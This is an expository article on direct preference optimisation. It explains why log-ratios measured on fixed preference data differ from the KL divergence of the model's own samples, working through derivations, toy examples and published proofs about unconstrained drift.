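# Measuring how far a DPO-trained model has drifted: preference data versus the model's own samples

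## DPO, the reference model and the log-ratio

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each prompt in the training data comes with one response that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected, and training shifts the model towards the first and away from the second. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to fit a model to people's preferences. DPO is still in use. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training (the stages that follow a model's first training on raw text), Lambert lists several models from late 2025 that relied on DPO or a close variant, including Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. Lambert regards DPO as a path to a solid model rather than the best one.

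DPO starts from a model that can already answer prompts, usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. A frozen copy of this model serves as the reference model. The copy that keeps training is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are words. Developers want the policy to learn the preferences in the training data without drifting far from the reference model. They can measure the drift on the fixed responses in that data or on responses the policy writes itself, and the two measurements can differ widely.

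### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. A special end token closes the response. The probability of a complete response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities at each step, the end token included:

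$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A language model is a probability distribution over all finite strings of tokens, of which there are infinitely many (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*). The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so a long response has a tiny probability. A hundred tokens with probability one half each give about 10⁻³⁰. People therefore usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

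To find the probability a model gives a text, software feeds the text through the model once and reads off the probability of each token. The model does not have to generate anything, so the text can come from any source.

The basic quantity in all that follows compares two such probabilities. The log-ratio of a response is

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π_θ is the policy and π_ref the reference model. It is zero when the two models give the response the same probability, positive when the policy has made it more likely, and negative when the policy has made it less likely. With natural logarithms, a log-ratio of 1 means a factor of about 2.7. The log-ratio is also a sum over tokens, a fact on which Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, built a token-by-token reading of DPO. Small shifts therefore add up. If the policy makes each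 of 500 tokens just 2% more likely, the response as a whole has a log-ratio of nearly 10 and is some 20,000 times more probable than before.

### The preference dataset

A preference dataset is a fixed collection of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The *DPO Trainer* documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, gives an example with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response "blue." and the rejected response "green." A person may decide which response is better, but Lambert notes that most recent DPO work takes its labels from a strong language model.

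The format has no field for who wrote the responses, and practice varies a good deal. In the recipe that Rafailov and colleagues recommend, the reference model writes both responses and people then pick one. Their own experiments followed it only in part:

- For a task on film reviews, the fine-tuned model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and a sentiment classifier ranked them.
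- For summaries of Reddit posts, the preference data came from samples of a different model with similar training.
- For dialogue, they used 170,000 conversations released by Anthropic, whose responses came from a large model they could not identify. With no matching SFT model to hand, they made a reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, to narrow the gap between the reference model and the data.

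Some later recipes use responses that the reference model didn't write. *Olmo 3* (2025) took its chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and its rejected ones from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B. People can also write the responses. DPO runs the same way in every case because it only needs text to score.

### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

RLHF uses the same kind of data in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response a score *r(x, y)*. They then train the policy by reinforcement learning to maximise

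$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy generates. The second is a penalty for drift, equal to a setting β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average log-ratio over those same responses. A larger β penalizes drift more heavily. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a policy trained to maximize reward without the penalty may produce only a handful of high-scoring answers.

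This objective has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log w(x,y)\big], \qquad w(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This would be a KL divergence if the weights *w* were a probability distribution, but they do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their own total fixes that:

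$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now a true KL divergence minus log *Z(x)*, and log *Z(x)* does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore *w* divided by its total:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

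To get the best policy's probability for each response, we multiply the reference model's probability by exp(*r*/β), then divide by *Z(x)* so that the probabilities sum to 1. We can't use this formula directly for a language model, because *Z(x)* is a sum over every possible response.

DPO gets round the obstacle by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

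It then relies on a standard statistical model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, a judge prefers *y_c* to *y_r* with probability σ(*r(x, y_c)* − *r(x, y_r)*), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log *Z(x)*, and the subtraction removes it:

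$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]$$

The bracket is the margin: the log-ratio of the chosen response minus the log-ratio of the rejected one. Putting the trainable policy π_θ in place of π* and asking it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

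$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta m_i}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of pairs in the dataset and *m_i* is the margin on pair *i*. Each term of the sum equals −log σ(β*m_i*).

β times a response's log-ratio serves as the reward, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. They also prove that dropping *Z(x)* from the reward loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy, and for every family of such equivalent reward functions, there is a policy whose implicit reward belongs to it.

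The RLHF objective averages over responses from the policy, whereas the DPO loss averages over pairs from the dataset. For each pair, the loss depends only on the margin. Log-ratios of +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one give a margin of 3. Log-ratios of −4 and −7 give the same margin and therefore the same loss, even though the policy has made both responses much less likely. A family of related methods also has losses that depend only on the margin. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write the family as one formula in which −log σ gives DPO, a squared distance from a target margin gives IPO, and a hinge function gives SLiC.

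### Two KL divergences from one log-ratio

Because a log-ratio describes only one response and drift is a property of the whole distribution, measuring drift means averaging log-ratios over many responses. The result depends on where those responses come from.

The reverse KL divergence averages the log-ratio over responses drawn from the policy. This is the penalty in the RLHF objective:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\text{log-ratio of } y\big]$$

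The forward KL divergence averages the negative of the log-ratio over responses drawn from the reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\text{log-ratio of } y\big]$$

The "sky" example is small enough to work through. Suppose the reference model answers "blue." with probability 0.6 and "green." with probability 0.3, leaving 0.1 for everything else. Give "blue." a reward of 1 and all other responses 0, and set β to 1. Then *Z* is about 2.03, and the formula for the best policy gives these values:

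| Response | Reference model | Best policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue." | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.29 |
| "green." | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.71 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.71 |

The margin between "blue." and "green." is 1.00, which equals the difference in reward because *Z* cancels. Weighting the log-ratios by the policy's probabilities gives a reverse KL of 0.095 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Weighting them by the reference model's probabilities and changing the sign gives a forward KL of 0.108 nats. The two values are close because the policy has barely moved, but they can differ more once it moves further. A plain average of the log-ratios over the chosen and the rejected response gives −0.21, which can't be either divergence because a KL divergence is never negative.

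Such a table can't be built for a real model. The exact sum runs over an infinite set of strings, as Amini and colleagues note, so people estimate it from samples. Wolfe's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* describes how to do this for the reverse KL. The current policy, not the reference model, generates a response to a prompt. Both models then score every token of the response, and the policy's summed log-probability minus the reference model's is one sample of the divergence. Averaging over many responses and prompts gives the estimate. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from the same course, gives nearly identical code, which also starts by generating from the policy. The true divergence is never negative, but individual log-ratios can be, and so can an estimate from few samples.

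### What a training log records

DPO does not require sampling from the model during training, which was one of its main selling points. For each preference pair, the model being trained and the reference model each score both responses, giving four log-probabilities. The sample code that Rafailov and colleagues published with the original paper computes both the loss and the implicit rewards from those numbers. Developers can also score the dataset with the reference model once, before training, and store the results.

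The logs reflect this. Hugging Face's list of logged metrics for DPO includes:

- the average implicit reward of the chosen responses, and of the rejected ones;
- the average difference between the two, which the log labels "margins" and which is β times the margin defined above;
- accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward;
- the average log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected responses.

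All of these come from the fixed pairs, and the list doesn't include KL divergence. The sample output in Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* reports much the same metrics. At step 50, it shows an accuracy of 0.57 and a loss of 0.684. A policy identical to its reference model has a margin of zero on every pair, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. The loss at step 50 is only slightly lower, so this run had barely begun to separate the pairs.

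Hugging Face multiplies the log-ratio by β before logging it, which is easy to forget when reading the curves. At β = 0.1, the default in the original paper, a chosen reward of −2 means a log-ratio of −20, so the policy is about 500 million times less likely to produce that response than it was before training.

In the online variant of DPO described in Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer* documentation, the current policy writes new responses throughout training, and a reward model or another judge compares them. The trainer logs the mean KL divergence between the current model and the reference model. Once the new responses exist, estimating this divergence takes little computation beyond scoring them. Ordinary DPO requires a separate round of generation to get the same estimate.

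Whether that is worth the trouble depends on how much one trusts the derivation. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms", which includes the KL constraint, and Thinking Machines' guide repeats the claim. Rafailov and colleagues also checked drift directly in one setting, a film-review task. Every 100 training steps, they measured average reward and reverse KL on test prompts, and DPO achieved more reward at any given KL than PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most common in RLHF. However, they took this measurement outside the training loop, and the usual training log includes nothing similar.

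The derivation establishes the equivalence only for the optimal policy, so β may not limit drift during training, and the drift needs to be measured. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, states that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. Later proofs show that even a policy with the lowest possible loss can violate the constraint. At the end of a DPO run, a developer has a detailed record of log-ratios, but only for texts that the current policy did not write. Can the developer tell from these log-ratios how far the model has moved?

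## What an average over the dataset estimates

What the average log-ratio estimates depends on which responses it is averaged over. Only responses sampled from the current policy give the reverse KL, so an average over the preference dataset generally doesn't estimate it. The other averages also have exact meanings, and under some conditions one of them is the forward KL.

### One identity for every source of responses

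To keep the formulas short, leave out the prompt and write a response's log-ratio as ℓ(*y*). Suppose the responses come from some source μ, which might be a group of people, another language model, the reference model or the policy itself. The log-ratio equals log(μ/π_ref) minus log(μ/π_θ), so averaging it over responses from μ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\ell(y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

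The average is a difference between two divergences. It is positive when the policy predicts the source's responses better than the reference model does, and negative when it predicts them worse.

If the source is the policy, the second term is zero and the average is the reverse KL. A single response from the policy gives an unbiased estimate, as Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, but that estimate is very noisy. If the source is the reference model, the first term is zero and the average is minus the forward KL. Both KLs are positive once the two models differ, so the average log-ratio is above zero on the policy's responses and below zero on the reference model's. Estimating the forward KL requires only samples from the frozen reference model, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note in *The Importance of Online Data*, so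 a developer can generate them once and keep them.

Chosen and rejected responses usually follow neither distribution, because a judge has sorted them. Both terms then remain, and the average can have either sign. The average log-ratio on the chosen responses can even be exactly zero when the policy has moved a long way, as long as the policy predicts those responses as well on average as the reference model did.

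### Same log-ratios, different drift

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses. The dataset contains one pair, a chosen and a rejected response. The other two, one common and one rare, are absent from it. Here are two policies that DPO training might produce:

| Response | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B | Log-ratio, A | Log-ratio, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chosen | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
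| rejected | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.010 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| common other | 0.599 | 0.8885 | 0.090 | +0.39 | −1.90 |
| rare other | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.800 | +0.39 | +6.68 |

Both policies lower the pair's total probability by 0.29. Policy A spreads the remaining 0.89 over the other two responses in the reference model's proportions. Policy B puts most of the 0.89 on the rare response, and the common response also loses probability.

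A training log would be identical for the two. The log-ratios of the pair are the same, so the margin is 2.30 for both, and at β = 0.1 the DPO loss is 0.585 for both. The reverse KL is very different:

$$\text{A:}\quad 0.10(-0.69) + 0.01(-3.00) + 0.89(0.39) = 0.25$$

$$\text{B:}\quad 0.10(-0.69) + 0.01(-3.00) + 0.09(-1.90) + 0.80(6.68) = 5.08$$

Policy B has drifted twenty times as far as policy A, and nearly all of its drift comes from one response that is not in the dataset. The forward KL differs less (0.50 nats for A and 1.87 for B) because the reference model rarely produces the response on which B has changed most.

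B's reverse KL could be larger without any change to the pair's log-ratios. If the reference model's probability for the rare response were lowered to one in a billion, and the difference added to the common response, B's reverse KL would be about 16 nats. Song and colleagues prove that a policy can fit its preference data accurately and still have an infinite reverse KL.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose policy C reduces the rejected response's probability to 2 × 10⁻⁹ and scales up each of the other three by a factor of 1.25. The rejected log-ratio is then −18.4, which looks like a collapse on a training curve. But the policy almost never produces the rejected response, so that log-ratio has almost no weight in the reverse KL. Nearly everything the policy produces has a log-ratio of log 1.25, or 0.22.

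| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-ratio | −0.69 | −0.69 | +0.22 |
| Rejected log-ratio | −3.00 | −3.00 | −18.4 |
| Margin | 2.30 | 2.30 | 18.6 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.25 | 5.08 | 0.22 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.50 | 1.87 | 3.51 |

C has moved much further than A or B when measured on the pair, but it has the smallest reverse KL of the three. Log-ratios on the dataset are therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the reverse KL.

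The actual probabilities of the pair, unlike their ratios, do give a lower bound on the reverse KL. Among all policies that give the chosen response probability 0.10 and the rejected one 0.01, policy A has the smallest reverse KL, because it leaves the other responses in their old proportions. A developer who knew those probabilities would therefore know that the reverse KL was at least 0.25 nats. For a language model, this bound is almost useless, because each response has such a small probability. If a policy removes a response that had probability *p* under the reference model and scales up the rest proportionally, the reverse KL is −log(1 − *p*). A response of a hundred tokens can easily have a *p* of 10⁻³⁰. Removing 100,000 such responses in this way would give a reverse KL of only about 10⁻²⁵ nats.

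In a real network, an update that makes one response less likely also changes the probabilities of many similar responses, and drift comes from that wider change. The log-ratios on the dataset may well correlate with this change, but they don't measure it.

### Reading the chosen log-ratio as a forward KL

The log-ratio of the chosen responses often falls during DPO, even though training is supposed to favour them. One explanation treats the fall as a measurement of drift. In their work on scaling laws, Rafailov and colleagues take it over from the earlier paper *From r to Q*. Before DPO, developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses. Samples from the reference model should then resemble the chosen responses, so an average over one should be close to an average over the other:

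$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{chosen}}\big[\ell(y)\big] \approx \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\ell(y)\big] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Under this interpretation, the average chosen log-ratio must be negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model, and its magnitude is the forward KL.

The approximation relies on a strong assumption. By the identity above, the left side is KL(chosen ‖ π_ref) − KL(chosen ‖ π_θ), which in general equals minus the forward KL only if the reference model reproduces the distribution of chosen responses exactly. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses reduces the first term, since maximising their probability amounts to minimising that divergence, but it doesn't bring the term to zero.

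A weaker version of the argument assumes only that fine-tuning has already made the chosen responses as probable, on average, as the network can make them. Further changes to the network then cannot make them more probable on average. This would explain the direction of the fall, but it would not justify interpreting the size of the fall as a forward KL.

Song and colleagues object to the assumption itself, arguing that it is more natural for the reference model to generate both responses in a pair and for a judge to pick one. The two responses together then follow the reference model's distribution, but the chosen ones alone don't. They add that developers often use data collected beforehand, and that sampling can miss responses that have low probability under the reference model.

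The size of the error under their account is easy to work out. Let *F* be the forward KL, and let *c* and *r* be the average log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected responses. If the reference model generated both members of each pair, then

$$\frac{c + r}{2} = -F \qquad\text{and so}\qquad c = -F + \frac{c - r}{2}$$

The difference *c* − *r* is the average margin, which DPO is designed to increase. Using −*c* as the forward KL understates the divergence by half this margin. With a forward KL of 10 nats and an average margin of 12, the chosen log-ratio would be −4 and the rejected one −16, so a developer who looked only at the chosen responses would report 4 nats. If the margin were 24, the chosen log-ratio would be +2 and the estimate −2, but a KL divergence can't be negative.

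The same equation suggests that averaging over the chosen and rejected responses together gives a better estimate. This average estimates the forward KL only if the reference model generated both responses by ordinary sampling, with no filtering afterwards. The pairs should also be held out from training, since the policy has been fitted to the training pairs. Few datasets meet all these conditions.

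Even data generated by the starting model can differ from that model's distribution. In *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained models on their own solutions to mathematics problems. The starting model wrote eight solutions to each problem at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens. They then dropped every problem on which all eight were right or all eight were wrong. Both the temperature and the filter shift the data away from the model's distribution, so even the pooled average would only approximate the forward KL.

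Oh and colleagues trained a model with a simple offline objective that rewards correct solutions and penalises incorrect ones, and the log-ratios of both fell during training. The correct solutions were selected from the model's samples, as in Song and colleagues' account, but the model had not first been fine-tuned on them. So the log-ratio of good responses can fall without the fine-tuning step that the forward-KL argument assumes. Oh and colleagues attribute the fall to tokens that correct and incorrect solutions share. Their loss was not DPO's, though they note reports of the same pattern with DPO on mathematics.

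They also used a dataset average inside the training loss of one of their baselines, KTO. This relative of DPO compares each response's log-ratio with a reference point, which they set to the mean log-ratio over the dataset. This mean is again a difference between two divergences. It increases as the policy predicts the dataset better, and it can be negative no matter how far the policy has moved.

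Rafailov and colleagues offer some evidence that the chosen log-ratio is informative. They trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and measured the chosen log-ratio on held-out data. They plotted the quality of the summaries, as judged by GPT-4, against the square root of the negated log-ratio. Quality rose and then declined, much as it did when plotted against KL divergence. In those runs, the chosen log-ratio was a usable sign of overtraining. However, the plot doesn't test the approximation, because that would require samples from the reference model.

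Even if the approximation held, it would give the forward KL, but the objective behind DPO penalises the reverse KL. The two can rank policies in opposite orders. For example, policy C has almost twice the forward KL of policy B but less than a twentieth of its reverse KL.

### Reweighting the dataset

Statistics has a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution with samples from another. Each sample gets an importance weight, which is its probability under the distribution we want divided by its probability under the one it came from. For the reverse KL this gives

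$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,\ell(y)\right]$$

Amini and colleagues use this formula with an older copy of the policy as μ. In reinforcement learning, one set of machines often generates responses while another trains the model, so the responses are slightly out of date by the time training uses them. The two versions are then nearly the same, so most weights stay near 1.

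The formula is much harder to apply to a preference dataset because it requires μ(*y*), the probability that the original process would write each response. This probability is unknown for text written by people or by an unidentified model.

It is also exact only if μ can produce every response that the policy can. Suppose that μ in the four-response example produces the chosen and the rejected response half the time each, and never the other two. The weights for policies A and B are then 0.2 and 0.02, and the estimate for both is

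$$0.5(0.2)(-0.69) + 0.5(0.02)(-3.00) = -0.10$$

More data won't help, because −0.10 is exactly the pair's contribution to the reverse KL. The average misses the rest, which is 0.35 nats for A and 5.18 nats for B.

If the reference model supplies the responses instead, μ has full coverage and the formula is correct on average, but the variance can make it useless. For policy B, the rare response has a weight of 800 and a log-ratio of 6.68, so each appearance adds about 5,350 to the sum. It appears on average once in a thousand samples. With 500 samples, there is a 61% chance that it never appears, and the estimate is then about −0.27. If it appears once, the estimate is about 10.4. No sample of this size gives an estimate close to the true 5.08.

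Reaching a standard error of half a nat would take about 114,000 samples from the reference model, but only 42 from policy B. Policy B produces the rare response 80% of the time, so even a sample of ten responses will almost certainly include it.

Coverage is how well μ includes the responses a policy may produce. Song and colleagues define it by the largest value of π(*y*)/μ(*y*) over all prompts and responses, which is also the largest importance weight. With the reference model as μ, this value is 1.48 for policy A and 800 for policy B. It can become enormous for whole responses from a language model, because small shifts in the token probabilities multiply.

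A small reverse KL doesn't guarantee good coverage either. Song and colleagues calculate that when the reverse KL is at most ε, the ratio for a response of probability π(*y*) can still be as large as exp(ε/π(*y*)). If a policy gives 5% of its probability to a response that is 22,000 times less likely under the reference model, and keeps the relative probabilities of all other responses the same, its reverse KL is only about 0.45 nats. Reweighting therefore works best when the policy has moved little in every part of its distribution, which a developer can't confirm from the dataset.

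### The penalty inside the DPO loss

So far we have used the dataset to measure drift. DPO also relies on it to limit drift during training, and the same mismatch appears there.

Take the loss on one pair with margin *m*. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so *m* is zero. While β*m* is still small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta m}\right) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta m}{2} + \frac{\beta^2 m^2}{8}$$

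Minimising the second term on the right increases the margin, which is how the policy learns the preference. The third term penalises margins far from zero. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) derives this expansion for a family of losses and calls the squared term, averaged over the dataset, the offline regularisation. This is the only term in the loss that restrains the policy at this stage.

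The penalty also weakens as DPO training goes on. The quadratic approximation to the DPO loss reaches its minimum at *m* = 2/β, a margin of 20 when β is 0.1, and if it were exact, the policy would stop there. But the true loss on a pair always keeps decreasing as the margin grows, though more and more slowly. IPO's loss is itself quadratic, so it keeps the full penalty. Tang and colleagues conclude that DPO needs a larger β than IPO to restrain the policy equally.

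The penalty also misses any change that the two responses share. Tang and colleagues write that it is smallest when the policy and the reference model agree on every response that μ can produce, but it can be just as small without that agreement if μ leaves some responses out. In the four-response example, a policy could halve the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response and give the freed 0.20 to the rare response. The margin and the penalty would both be zero, while the reverse KL would be 0.93 nats. If the policy instead halved only the rejected response's probability and gave the freed 0.10 to the common response, the margin would be 0.69 and the penalty would be positive, but the reverse KL would be only 0.04 nats.

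Still, the squared margin has a close connection to the reverse KL. It concerns the gradients, meaning the directions in which the two quantities change as training adjusts the network's parameters θ. Write *s*(*y*) for the gradient of log π_θ(*y*). Probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of *s* over the policy's own responses is zero. Differentiating the reverse KL gives two terms, and the second of them vanishes for that reason:

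$$\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\ell(y)\,s(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[s(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\ell(y)\,s(y)\big]$$

For a pair of responses *y*₁ and *y*₂, the margin is ℓ(*y*₁) − ℓ(*y*₂), and half its square has the gradient

$$\nabla\, \tfrac{1}{2} m^2 = m\,\nabla m = \big(\ell(y_1) - \ell(y_2)\big)\big(s(y_1) - s(y_2)\big)$$

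Multiplying out gives four products. Suppose that the policy generated the two responses independently. Then ℓ(*y*₁)*s*(*y*₁) and ℓ(*y*₂)*s*(*y*₂) each average to the gradient of the reverse KL. The two mixed products average to zero, since each contains an independent *s* whose average is zero. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla\, \tfrac{1}{2} m^2\right] = 2\,\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

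Tang and colleagues state this result without the factor of 2. In their appendix, the derivative of ½*m*² keeps a ½ that should have cancelled with the exponent.

Other work confirms the factor of two. Tang and Munos show that half the square of a single log-ratio, for a response from the policy, has exactly the same gradient as the reverse KL. In *VarGrad*, Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) prove the same for half the variance of the log-ratio. Half the average squared margin between independent responses equals the whole variance, as the appendix by Tang and colleagues notes, so its gradient must be twice that of the reverse KL.

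As a numerical example, suppose a model has only two possible responses. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and θ is the log-odds of the first response under the policy. The margin between the two responses is 1.386, and its derivative with respect to θ is 1. The derivative of the reverse KL is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.386 = 0.22. Two responses sampled independently from the policy differ 32% of the time, and otherwise their margin is zero, so the pairwise gradient is 0.32 × 1.386 = 0.44.

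The missing factor doesn't affect the direction of the gradient, and the argument by Tang and colleagues survives it. It does matter for the meaning of β. Assume that the policy generates the pairs independently, that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, and that the differences in reward and the values of β*m* are small. Expanding the gradient of the DPO loss in the same way then gives

$$\nabla\,\text{loss} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

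The expression in the large brackets is the RLHF objective with the same β. Without the factor of two in the penalty, β would appear to restrain the policy half as strongly as it does in RLHF. So early in training, and on pairs from the current policy, DPO follows the RLHF objective, including its penalty for drift.

The identity applies only to gradients. Richter and colleagues warn that it holds only if the sampling distribution stays fixed during differentiation. The values of half the variance and the reverse KL are close only when the policy is near the reference model. They are 0.08 and 0.095 nats in the "sky" example, where the policy had barely moved, but 0.11 and 0.25 nats for policy A.

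In ordinary DPO, the preference pairs are distributed like the current policy's own samples only briefly, if at all. If the reference model generated the dataset, the pairs match the policy at the first step and become less typical of it with each later step. If another model generated them, they never match. In either case, the gradient of the penalty is an average over responses that the policy might hardly ever produce, and a training step that lowers the penalty can raise the reverse KL.

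Tang and colleagues built a small counterexample using continuous distributions in place of text. The reference distribution has three humps, and the policy is the same curve shifted sideways by a distance *c*, the only parameter that training changes. The data come from three narrower humps at random positions. The squared penalty and the reverse KL are both zero at *c* = 0, but the penalty has several other local minima, some of them far from zero, where the reverse KL is not low. Gradient descent on the penalty can get stuck in one of these. Tang and colleagues describe their settings as fairly ad hoc and say they needed five or fewer simulations to find such a case. Near *c* = 0 the two curves rise and fall together. Similarly, in a summarisation model they trained, the two quantities were well correlated only while the penalty stayed small.

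## Proofs that the DPO loss can leave unseen responses unconstrained

Tang and colleagues had to search for a case in which the penalty misleads. No search is needed if the policy can take any form, because the DPO loss then depends on almost nothing about the policy. Two groups proved versions of this in 2024. The proofs are short, but how much they imply for real models depends on their assumptions.

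### Flat directions in the loss

In their work on scaling laws, Rafailov and colleagues rewrite the loss with vectors. For a single prompt, they collect the policy's log-ratios in a vector ℓ with one entry per possible response. A preference pair becomes a vector *q* of the same length, with +1 at the chosen response, −1 at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of the two vectors is the margin, so the loss depends on the policy only through the products *q_i* · ℓ, one for each pair *i*.

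If a vector *u* satisfies *q_i* · *u* = 0 for every pair, adding it to ℓ changes no margin, so the loss stays the same. These vectors form the null space of the matrix whose rows are the vectors *q_i*.

The simplest example has the same negative number at both responses of a pair and zeros elsewhere, which makes both responses less likely by the same factor. If one of them also appears in another pair, the change has to include the other response in that pair. Suppose judges preferred A to B and B to C. Lowering only A and B would shrink the margin of B over C, so C must fall by the same factor too. Responses linked through shared pairs must therefore all change by the same factor, and such a change is always possible.

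The policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so any probability the group loses goes to responses outside it. The DPO loss does not depend on which of those responses receive it.

A policy over *n* possible responses has *n* − 1 free numbers, and a single preference pair constrains one of them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of exactly 100 tokens.

Rafailov and colleagues state this as a proposition, adapted from earlier work by Hejna and colleagues. If the null space contains a nonzero vector that changes only responses in the dataset, and every prompt has some response that the dataset lacks, then the loss has infinitely many minima that put weight on out-of-distribution responses.

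Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three responses and two contradictory labels. One judge preferred *y*₁ to *y*₂, another preferred *y*₂ to *y*₁, and nobody compared *y*₃ with anything. The loss is lowest when the margin is zero. If the reference model gives *y*₁ and *y*₂ equal probability, every policy that also gives them equal probability reaches this minimum, including (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The paper also lists (0, 0, 1), but that is only a limit, since the margin is undefined when both probabilities are zero. If the reference model is (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), the reverse KL is 0.01 nats at (0.5, 0.5, 0) and approaches 4.6 nats as the policy approaches (0, 0, 1), while the loss stays at log 2.

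Every preference dataset meets the first condition, because the probabilities in a linked group can always fall together. Rafailov and colleagues consider this condition the harder one to meet, and use the contradictory labels to meet it. What the contradictory labels actually do is put the minimum at a finite margin. If both judges had preferred *y*₁, the loss would approach zero as the probability of *y*₂ approached zero, however the policy divided the remaining probability between *y*₁ and *y*₃.

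A reward model fitted to the same pairs has the same flat directions, since the pairs contain no information about how *y*₃ compares with the other two responses. But in RLHF, the next stage limits how much the reward model's errors can affect the policy. In DPO the implicit reward and the policy are the same object, so wherever the pairs leave the reward unconstrained, the policy is unconstrained too.

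### Accurate rewards and infinite drift

Song and colleagues ask what a dataset would need for DPO to come with a guarantee. They treat the case in which the reference model wrote the responses, and distinguish two kinds of coverage:

- Global coverage means that π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*) stays below some constant *C* for every policy and every response. One such policy always gives the reference model's least likely response, so *C* is at least 1 divided by that response's probability.
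- Local coverage requires such a limit only for policies whose reverse KL is below a given value.

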